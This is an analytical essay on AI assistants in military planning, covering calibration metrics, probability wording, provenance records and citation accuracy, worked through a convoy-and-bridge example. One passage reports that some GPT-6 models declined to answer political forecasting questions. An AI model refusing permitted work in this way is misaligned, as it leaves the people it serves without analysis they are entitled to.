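Corbett intends AGAMOTTO's predictions to appear as a range of outcomes that depend on the enemy's routes, intent and strength, but notes that the Army's command systems have no effective way of displaying such uncertainty. AGAMOTTO does not report odds of success, which is wise because the odds from a simulation hold only within its assumptions. If a staff simulates the northern route 1,000 times with a 90 percent chance that the bridge is usable, the convoy will be late about 100 times. With a 75 percent chance, it will be late about 250 times. Neither result is evidence about the real bridge, and running the model a million times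 would make the answer more precise but no more accurate. The assumptions about fighting are shakier than those about bridges. Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few models of combat that do not rest on physics.

Simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. North has the earlier average arrival time as long as the chance that the bridge is usable exceeds 60 percent, the point at which both routes average 10 hours. Officers who care about average arrival time therefore don't need to settle whether the true figure is 80 or 90 percent. If they care only about the deadline, south is better at any figure below 100 percent. Staff can use the simulation to work out both answers, but they have to decide for themselves which measure to use.

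### Choosing what matters most

That choice is about priorities, and better estimates don't settle it. The southern route takes 10 hours. Compared with that, going north offers a 90 percent chance of gaining four hours and a 10 percent chance of arriving too late. North is the better choice if arriving too late is less than nine times as bad as gaining four hours is good. The figure of nine comes from the data, but how bad lateness is depends on what the convoy is for. If it carries blood for a field hospital that will run out in 12 hours, lateness may be a hundred times as bad. If it carries spare tents, the commander may be glad to take the risk.

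An assistant could try to learn the commander's priorities from past decisions and apply them. This is a reasonable way to prepare a draft, but the draft would reflect what the commander has tended to want. The commander may want something else this time and has to answer for the choice.

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that someone with authority has to set priorities, because they are not in the data for an algorithm to discover. Christopher Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in real campaign planning, mostly an Anthropic model on classified networks. The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities.

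The planners asked the models for different ways of framing the command's purpose. Each framing looked tidy and defensible but had a flaw, usually that it promoted one role at the expense of another. Since new framings took almost no effort to produce, the planners could generate several, find where each one failed and ask why. They concluded that no single framing would work. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, and the commander set priorities within each.

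In the convoy case, a staff working this way would put three plans side by side. Going north fails if the bridge is down. Going south fails if higher headquarters brings the deadline forward by more than two hours. Waiting for the drone fails if the inspection takes more than two hours and the bridge turns out to be unusable. The commander can see which assumptions each plan depends on, which a table of scores tends to hide.

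Denzel's account is one participant's report, with no comparison group and no measure of whether the resulting plan was better. A staff could also have noticed without AI that its headquarters had several incompatible jobs. The models made it easier to try out alternatives, but Denzel warns that this ease is dangerous. Staffs can now get a balanced, well-written plan instantly, and he has seen them treat it as a substitute for a decision. He therefore wants staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated framing fails, rather than only state that humans remain in charge.

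The practice will work only if someone can find where a plan would fail. Several plans from one model may share an assumption, and comparing them will not reveal it. Someone then has to think of an explanation or a danger that none of the plans includes.

### Can AI think of what everyone has missed?

The dispute over whether AI can do this concerns abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence and then testing it. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that war demands abductive reasoning, while machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. They add that more data will not fix this. William Barry and Blair Wilcox took up the argument in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, and Wilcox and Metcalf repeat that generative AI cannot reason abductively because of how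 it is designed.

Their evidence comes from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which students on a basic course for Army strategists used the AI system Donovan to help them propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the system's first recommendation. The facilitator then remarked that nobody had mentioned Taiwan, and that student papers had been leaving it out ever since it faded from the news. Taiwan was also missing from the scenario and from Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that no amount of prompting can produce this kind of insight if the model is limited.

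This is weak support for so strong a claim, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, which does not show that students cannot reason abductively. Taiwan is also not an unprecedented idea. Writers on US-China relations often discuss it, so a model trained on their work had plenty of material for making the connection. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report that anyone asked the system what the papers had left out. The exercise does illustrate that people and a tool can miss the same thing, and that someone who has watched several groups of students may notice it.

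The argument from design is also doubtful, because how a model learns need not determine what it can do afterwards. A medical student also learns from past cases, and can then work out what is probably wrong with a patient whose combination of symptoms is new. Wilcox and Metcalf also define abduction more broadly than usual, as deciding in the face of the "unknown and unknowable". In the ordinary sense of the word, a model reasons abductively whenever it suggests why a program has crashed. It is not clear that generals can reason abductively either, if that means knowing the unknowable.

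Pfaff thinks AI is particularly valuable for supporting abductive reasoning, because it can detect anomalies in masses of data and propose explanations. He also writes that AI can augment but not replicate human skill at such inferences, so his view is closer to his colleagues' than it first sounds.

Research on language models offers evidence for both sides. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also tested a range of models, concluded in April that their abductive reasoning "remains at an early stage". According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), published in September, most earlier work found that models struggled and that people consistently did better. But such results go out of date quickly. *AbductionBench* (2026), a new test from November, cites an older set of detective puzzles whose title calls them "undoable for GPT-3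 and challenging for GPT-4", and both models are now long obsolete. By late 2026 AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, so the claim that they can only return what was in their training data is no longer credible. That doesn't show that they are good at guessing what an enemy intends, because mathematicians can check a proof, while a staff may never learn whether its guess was right.

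The usual tests are also easier than a staff's problem because they supply the possible answers. The September experiment, for instance, gave 120 people two observations and asked them to pick the better of two explanations. A staff has to come up with the explanations itself, and the enemy may be trying to make the wrong one look better. *Wiring the 'Why'* calls for tests of producing explanations as well as selecting them, and for tests that connect explanations to their consequences. The War College could run one cheaply by giving the July scenario to several current models, asking each what the students' papers had overlooked, and counting how often they mention Taiwan.

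For planning, whether a model sometimes adds a possibility that the officers missed matters more than whether it can match a good officer. Suppose no vehicle has crossed the northern bridge since dawn, and the staff thinks the bridge is down. The assistant suggests that it may be intact and that the enemy is holding fire until a valuable target drives onto it. The suggestion may well be wrong, but it means the drone should also search the hills around the bridge. Checking each extra suggestion takes up part of the hour before the convoy has to leave, so the staff can check only a few.

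## Stating confidence so that planners can rely on it

Staff who can check only a few things before the convoy leaves need to know which of the assistant's statements are most likely to be wrong. The assistant may give a confidence level for each statement, such as the 90 percent for the bridge. How far the officer can rely on that number depends partly on how the software produces it and partly on how she interprets it.

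### Scoring a record

An assistant is calibrated if the things it rates 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. Suppose the staff checks the last 40 bridges that the assistant rated 90 percent likely to be usable, and finds that 30 were. That is 75 percent, so the assistant's confidence was 15 percentage points above its results.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a record with many levels of confidence. An evaluator sorts the statements into bins, often ten of equal width, measures the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

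ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

N is the number of statements, n_b the number in bin b, c_b their average stated confidence, and a_b the share that proved right. All 40 bridge statements fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.15. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result can change with how the evaluator draws the bins.

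The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each stated probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Suppose an assistant gives each of 40 bridges a 90 percent chance of being usable, and 30 turn out to be usable. Its Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for usable and 0 for unusable, so a lower score is better. Each of the 30 usable bridges adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 10 unusable ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 8.4, and dividing by 40 gives 0.21. If the assistant had said 75 percent every time, it would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 0.15 gap between the stated 90 percent and the actual 75 percent. The remaining 0.1875 comes from not knowing which bridges were unusable.

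An improvement of 0.0225, though small, matters a good deal to the convoy. At 75 percent, the risk of arriving late on the northern route rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the average journey from 7 hours to 8.5. North is now the better choice only if arriving late is less than three times as bad as gaining four hours is good, whereas at 90 percent the limit was nine times.

Forty statements are enough to show that the assistant is miscalibrated, because a calibrated one would do this badly only about once in 200 such records, provided the bridges fail independently and not, say, in a single flood. But they are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent. At 60 percent, the northern route no longer has the better average arrival time.

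An assistant's confidence estimates can be well calibrated and still not help a planner tell one case from another. If three-quarters of the bridges in a region are usable and the assistant gives 75 percent for every one, its calibration error is zero, but the officer can't tell which bridges are more likely to be usable. Suppose another assistant gives 95 percent for 20 bridges, of which 19 are usable, and 55 percent for 20 others, of which 11 are usable. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the first assistant (lower is better), and the officer can see which bridges to inspect.

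Discrimination is the ability to separate right statements from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right statement has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The assistant that always gives 75 percent scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random. The other scores 0.77, and a perfect one would score 1.

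Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecast that gives the usual rate for every question, regardless of its content. In a quiet region where 95 percent of bridges are usable, an assistant that always forecasts 95 percent scores 0.0475 without using any information about individual bridges.

### Where a language model's number comes from

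A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Designers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. If the question is whether a bridge is usable, they can read off the probability of "yes". For longer answers they multiply the probabilities of the tokens, but the result shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 95 percent each come to only 36 percent. A model may also divide its probability between phrases that mean the same thing, such as "the bridge is usable" and "vehicles can cross". Many commercial providers don't release the probabilities. The additional training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant also tends to make the probabilities less well calibrated, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, even when it makes the answers more accurate.

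The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. This can be done with any system, but the reply is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracks accuracy well, but the model's stated confidence varied almost independently of it. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the signal, calibration error fell substantially. A planning staff can't do this itself, but a vendor with access to the model's internals could.

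The way a question is asked also affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite findings that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, and shift their confidence towards what the user believes. An officer who wants a second opinion on the bridge should therefore present the claim to the assistant in a fresh session, as somebody else's, without revealing which answer she hopes for.

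Designers can also put the same question to the model ten times and count how often the answers agree. They usually group the answers by meaning first, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites earlier work in which one such measure, semantic entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. As with cross-checks between systems, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if every answer relies on the same outdated report.

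### Correcting the number

A staff that has kept a record can use it to correct future statements. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit past results. For example, 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of those odds by 2 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent, which matches the record for the bridges. The same correction lowers 99 percent to 91 percent and 60 percent to 55 percent.

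Temperature scaling improves the assistant's calibration but leaves the bridges in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't help the assistant pick out the doubtful ones. The correction also holds only while conditions stay close to those it was fitted under. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and the same applies to such corrections. A correction that staff fitted during exercises may be worthless once the enemy starts blowing up bridges.

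A developer can also train the model on how events turned out. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model trained this way with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) beat one with 235 billion on both Brier score and calibration error. An army could probably do the same for predictions about bridges, breakdowns and march times, which produce plenty of outcomes.

### Ranges and refusals

An assistant can give a set of answers that will contain the true one at a chosen rate, instead of a single answer with a percentage. The main technique is conformal prediction. Suppose the staff has records of 39 convoys for which the assistant forecast a journey time. The assistant ranks its errors from smallest to largest and takes the 36th, say 1.5 hours. It then puts that margin on either side of each new forecast, so 10 hours for the southern route becomes 8.5 to 11.5 hours, still within the 12-hour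 deadline.

If the new convoy is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the margin is at least 36 in 40, or 90 percent. This holds even if the forecasting model is poor, although a poor model will produce very wide ranges.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge is usable, the set may contain "usable", "unusable" or both. If it contains both, the assistant can't settle the question and the officer should send the drone.

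The guarantee applies to convoys on average, so the range might hold for nearly all daytime convoys and fail for many at night. It also assumes that the new convoy resembles the old ones, which is no longer true if an enemy has just moved into the valley.

An assistant can also decline to answer when it is unsure, but it then withholds many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25 percent of the time, the same error rate as the assistant in the bridge example. To get errors down to 5 percent of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. With 40 bridges, the assistant would report on only about 15, and the staff would have to scout the other 25. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still withhold about 28 percent of its right answers.

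One proposal is for models to answer with a hedge rather than stay silent, with each hedge reflecting how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This seems better for planning, since staff who receive a doubtful report on a bridge at least know where to look. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still sound sure.

### How well current models do

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so buyers have to rely on outside tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

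*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the models gave an answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although Google had released it more recently than most of the others. Planners may therefore need to recheck the stated confidence of a planning assistant when they move to a newer or cheaper version.

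Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models generally identified these and gave 25 percent as their confidence. That is encouraging for planning, where many questions are of this kind. However, 25 percent is an obvious default when a question has four options, and a planning staff's questions don't come with options.

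Forecasting real events is closer to a staff's work. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a given figure. The models could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, though they were almost equally accurate. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.06 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins, so GPT-6 Astra did about as well as this test can show.

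Searching made every model more accurate, and the best ones became as accurate as prediction markets on the 54 questions that had a market price. But it helped little or not at all on geopolitics, perhaps because most of what people publish about such events beforehand is commentary and competing predictions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some political questions, which could be a problem for a headquarters.

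Wang and colleagues found that several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement. Others applied a fact about one case to another on the same topic. A planning assistant could similarly give more weight to a driver's vivid story about a bridge than to that morning's engineer inspection, or use an inspection of the wrong bridge. In either case, it might state its conclusion with great confidence.

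AI forecasting has improved quickly. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026 several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but few military staffs employ superforecasters.

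A model may be most useful for adjusting a good existing estimate. On nearly 5,000 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model's Brier score on its own was 25 percent worse than that of a calibrated forecast from another source. Combining the two improved on that forecast by about 3 percent. If the engineers have a reliable estimate for the bridge, the assistant should start from it.

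Even excellent results on such tests say little about the judgement behind a campaign plan, where Pfaff counts calibration among the least helpful measures.

### Words and numbers

US intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to express probability in words or numbers. Their current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the agencies. It gives analysts seven terms, each with a range:

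| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale the assistant called the bridge "very likely" to be usable, when its record supported only "likely". But "likely" starts at 55 percent, and the northern route has the better average arrival time only if the chance that the bridge is usable is above 60 percent. An officer who reads only the word "likely" can't tell whether the chance is that high.

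Readers don't reliably know the ranges either. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors meant. With words alone, their answers overlapped with the official range by 32 percent on average. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, the overlap rose to 66 percent. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up box made little difference. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a study of 1,202 people and NATO's scale, numerical ranges worked better than words alone, with or without the words beside them.

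The order of the word and the number also seems to matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food safety document, describes experiments in which people tended to take "unlikely" to mean something that hardly ever happens, even when "20% chance" followed in brackets. Putting the number first removed this tendency. An assistant should therefore write "75 percent (likely)" rather than "likely (75 percent)". It could do this every time, which analysts do not. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale.

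One objection to giving probabilities as numbers is that they make guesses look scientific and so encourage commanders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them serving US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given in words or in numbers.

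Officers in one group of 199 were more cautious when confidence was stated in numbers. Their average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and their support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group, the average effect on support for action across all scenarios was small enough to be chance, and neither group showed any sign that numbers make officers reckless.

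The same research also found that when officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was greatest among the poorest estimators. Friedman and colleagues think training may correct this. Until it does, a staff officer who overrides the assistant's 75 percent with her own figure should have to keep a record too.

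### What readers conclude from an explanation

Most assistants answer in prose, and readers have to judge from it how sure to be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. Across the experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to test questions, usually with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

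Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had one of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is worrying for military planning, because a language model can produce a long, well-organised staff paper on any route, good or bad.

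The experiments also varied the wording of the explanations. Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and when the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers more accurately. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are now obsolete, but people probably still read explanations in the same way.

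An honest warning helps people who can act on it, such as a staff that can send a drone to check. It may only make other people use the tool less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedging made people accept fewer of an AI system's answers, both right and wrong, without making them more accurate.

Two hospital studies found other drawbacks. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), when the AI system displayed low confidence, users trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. The extra time is useful if the system is wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not a reliable sign of how well they had done. A vendor's report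 that users feel more confident with its display therefore does not show that they decide better.

The design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) would suit a military version of these studies. Cadets at West Point and members of the public had seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong, and was given with high or low confidence. Because confidence and accuracy vary separately, an experimenter can see whether people respond to good advice or just to confident advice. A planning version would instead give a staff an hour and a set of bridge reports.

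### What the assistant should show

An assistant should give a confidence level for each claim, such as the state of a bridge, rather than for the whole plan, because no one can check a probability for the whole plan. It should also show which claims must all be true for the plan to work. If a plan depends on five independent claims that are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 59 percent. Planners could miss this if the screen showed only the five separate figures.

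The assistant should state separately how likely something is and how good the evidence is. Suppose engineers inspected the bridge yesterday, found a crack, and put the chance that it will carry the trucks at 75 percent. Suppose instead that nobody has seen the bridge for a week, and 75 percent is the usual rate for bridges in the area. If the convoy had to leave immediately, the officer should treat the two estimates the same. If she has an hour, the drone is worth sending in the second case, because one look may settle whether the bridge will hold, but perhaps not in the first, because the engineers have already inspected it.

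Intelligence agencies have found it hard to keep likelihood and confidence separate. ODNI tells analysts not to put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, found that the confusion persisted, partly because agencies had never agreed on what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence mean. It gives an invented example of how this can produce nonsense, in which a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow but the analysts have low confidence in that judgment. An assistant could replace the confidence label with a description of the evidence, for instance "75 percent; no inspection for seven days".

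The directive also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgement. An assistant can do this with numbers. At 75 percent, the odds that the bridge is usable are 3 to 1. If a driver reports trucks turning back on the northern road, and the assistant's settings treat such a report as four times as likely if the bridge is down as if it is usable, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The southern route then has the better average arrival time. The assistant should display the factor of four as well as the result, because an officer who knows that drivers often turn back for other reasons may prefer a factor of two. That would give 60 percent, at which the two routes have the same average arrival time.

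If a second driver reports the same thing, the factor of four lowers the estimate to 16 percent. But if the second driver is only repeating the first, the assistant has counted one observation twice, and the estimate should have stayed at 43 percent.

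## Showing where the information came from

The assistant needs a record of where each report came from to avoid counting one observation twice. This provenance record shows the origin of a piece of information, its date, and what people or machines have done to it since. Wilcox and Pfaff want models to be transparent about data sources. But a link to the latest document about the bridge isn't enough, because that document may be several steps away from anyone who has looked at the bridge.

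### From a satellite image to a line in the plan

Suppose a satellite photographs the northern bridge, and the information travels to the convoy's order like this:

| Step | What someone or something writes | What the record should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | (a picture) | Which sensor took it, where and when |
| Analyst's note | "Span intact, two trucks crossing" | Who wrote it, and how clear the image was |
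| Database entry | "Bridge: usable" | A link to the note, who or what shortened it, and the date of the image |
| Summaries by the intelligence and transport sections | "Northern route open" | That both relied on the same entry |
| Assistant's draft | "Two reports confirm the bridge is usable" | The model's version, its instructions and the passages it read |
| Order | "Convoy crosses the bridge at 0900" | Who accepted the claim, and on what evidence |

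No one along the way made a gross error, but the order now assumes more than the analyst saw. "Span intact" has become "usable", although an intact bridge can still be too weak for a loaded convoy. A single image now appears as two reports. The date can also be wrong, because the database may show yesterday's date if a clerk corrected a map reference yesterday.

For each step, the staff needs to know where the information came from, its date, how reliable the source is, what changed, and whether a person or a machine changed it. The last detail matters because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. A tired clerk may mistype one entry, while a program with a faulty rule will get every similar entry wrong.

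The error in the assistant's draft is large enough to change the route. Suppose that before any reports arrive, the staff thinks the bridge is as likely to be usable as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each summary favours "usable" by 3 to 1, so the staff would be three times as likely to receive it if the bridge were usable as if it were not. If the two summaries were independent, the odds would be 1 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is 90 percent. But both come from one image, so the staff should count the evidence once, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

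A figure for two analysts who read the same image separately would fall somewhere between these figures. The second reading guards against a careless first one, but cloud over the bridge would affect both readings.

The image is also three weeks old, so the 75 percent describes the bridge as it was then. If attacks and floods put 10 percent of the area's usable bridges out of action each week, and nobody repairs them, the chance that the bridge is usable today is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 55 percent. That is below the 60 percent at which the two routes have the same average arrival time, so the southern route is now better on average as well as safer for the deadline. If the area loses only 1 percent of its usable bridges a week, the chance is still about 73 percent.

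An officer needs to know both the date of an image and how quickly what it shows can change. Marking all information as stale after a week would be too strict for a map of hills and too lax for an image of a bridge under attack.

### Existing ways to record sources

Militaries graded their sources long before they had AI. In NATO's system, a letter from A to F grades the source and a number from 1 to 6 grades the report. For the source, A means completely reliable and E means unreliable. For the report, 1 means other sources confirm it and 5 means it is improbable. F and 6 mean the source or report cannot be judged, which is different from a bad grade. Because the two grades are separate, a doubtful rumour from a usually reliable engineer would be graded B4.

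Double counting can also distort these grades. A report gets a 1, the top grade, when independent sources confirm it, so staff who mistook the transport section's summary for a second source could raise the bridge report to a 1.

An essay in The Cipher Brief by three former intelligence officers proposes managing AI like a human source. The officers recall brilliant sources whose reports checked out for months before it emerged that the sources had been filling gaps with plausible inference. They want users to record the question, the exact prompt, the output, which parts of it have support, what the users themselves believe, what they did, and whether the analysis held up afterwards.

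A planning staff could usefully copy that list. Giving the assistant its own grade would work less well, because it has never seen the bridge. If the staff graded it B because it usually summarises accurately, a rumour it summarised might also be marked B. The grade should stay with the original report, and the record should show that the assistant handled the report before it reached the planners.

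The US rules for sourcing finished intelligence analysis are in Intelligence Community Directive 206, a companion to the directive that sets the probability terms. It requires analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects each source's quality, such as its access or possible bias. It also provides for a summary of the sourcing's overall strength, where an analyst could write that the judgement about the bridge depends on one image. But the directive covers intelligence products, not convoy orders, so the citations may stop at the intelligence section.

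Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to show that existing directives gave enough guidance on disclosing AI tools, or else to produce a plan for updating them, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7510* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, lets software record the whole path. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing such as an image or a report, an activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity. In the convoy case, the image and the two summaries are entities, writing a summary is an activity, and the transport section is an agent.

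A program can then follow the links back from both summaries, find the same image, and warn the officer that both rest on one observation. This works only if every system on the path keeps such records and identifies the image in the same way. PROV doesn't assess the quality of the image, though a staff could attach the NATO grade to it.

A label is much simpler. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products that no person has touched, ExecutiveGov reported. The agency's then director, Frank Whitworth, wanted the president and combat commanders to understand the label, which means that nobody has checked the product. Many AI-assisted products don't carry it because a person touched them at some point.

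Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's findings about a case from spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as linked to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials found the error when they looked more closely, but by then armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air.

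CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the military did not respond to its questions. If the sources are right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a document that officers usually trust. A "machine-generated" label might not have applied, since a human analyst had handled the report. A field showing which claims came from the chatbot would have been more useful. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN the US government has no single standard for verifying the output of such tools.

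### What the model read and what it learned earlier

A planning assistant uses two kinds of data, and a vendor who offers "transparency" may mean transparency about either. The first is the documents and database entries that the software finds for a particular plan, plus whatever the officer types. The second is the enormous body of text that developers trained the assistant on, which affects how it interprets those documents and what it assumes when they leave something out.

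The software can log every document it gives the assistant for a plan, so the staff can have a nearly complete record of that material. Developers can say much less about the training data. They can disclose when the data end, broadly what kinds of material they used, whether they added military documents, and what gaps they know of. They usually can't trace a sentence of output back to particular training documents, and they may withhold details for commercial reasons. Pfaff writes that the specific data behind an AI system's claims, and the weight the system gave them, generally remain unknown.

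CSET advises commanders to ask whether the training data support the system's conclusions. In war they often may not, because combat data are scarce and are skewed by enemy deception and sensor placement. An AI assistant might rate attacks on small bridges as unlikely because few of the wars in its training data involved cheap drones.

The assistant should therefore mark claims that no document in the staff's files supports. Suppose it writes that bridges of this type can carry 40 tonnes. If the figure comes from the engineers' report, the assistant can link to the page. If the figure comes from the assistant's training, the screen should show that the files contain no source for it, so that the officer can ask an engineer.

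The assistant should record how it arrived at each number. Donovan, the system in Wilcox and Pfaff's wargame, would guess a movement time instead of calculating it. An officer can check a march time of 10 hours if it comes with the distance, the speed and the planned halts. A citation to a road map would not show whether the assistant had calculated the time.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

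AI assistants attach citations in several ways. Often, the software searches a collection of documents, gives the model the labeled passages that match best, and instructs it to put the labels next to its claims. Another program then turns the labels into links. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. A model working without a search tool may write a reference from memory, and the document may not exist.

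A planner can easily check that a cited document exists, but the document may not support the claim. An engineers' report that the assistant cites for the northern bridge may concern a different bridge on the same river, or it may confirm that the span is intact but give no load limit.

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models cite sources that don't fully support their answers. They checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. The rate for whole answers is higher because a single unsupported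 statement means the answer is not fully supported. A vendor could quote either rate, but the rate for whole answers may be more relevant to a plan.

Invented references also get past expert readers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1 percent of the papers, all of which had been through peer review. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark measures whether answers are true, so it doesn't show how often an assistant with access to the staff's files would cite them wrongly.

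The models in the 2025 study are obsolete, and current ones probably cite more accurately. But newer models still confuse similar cases, as Wang and colleagues found in their forecasting test.

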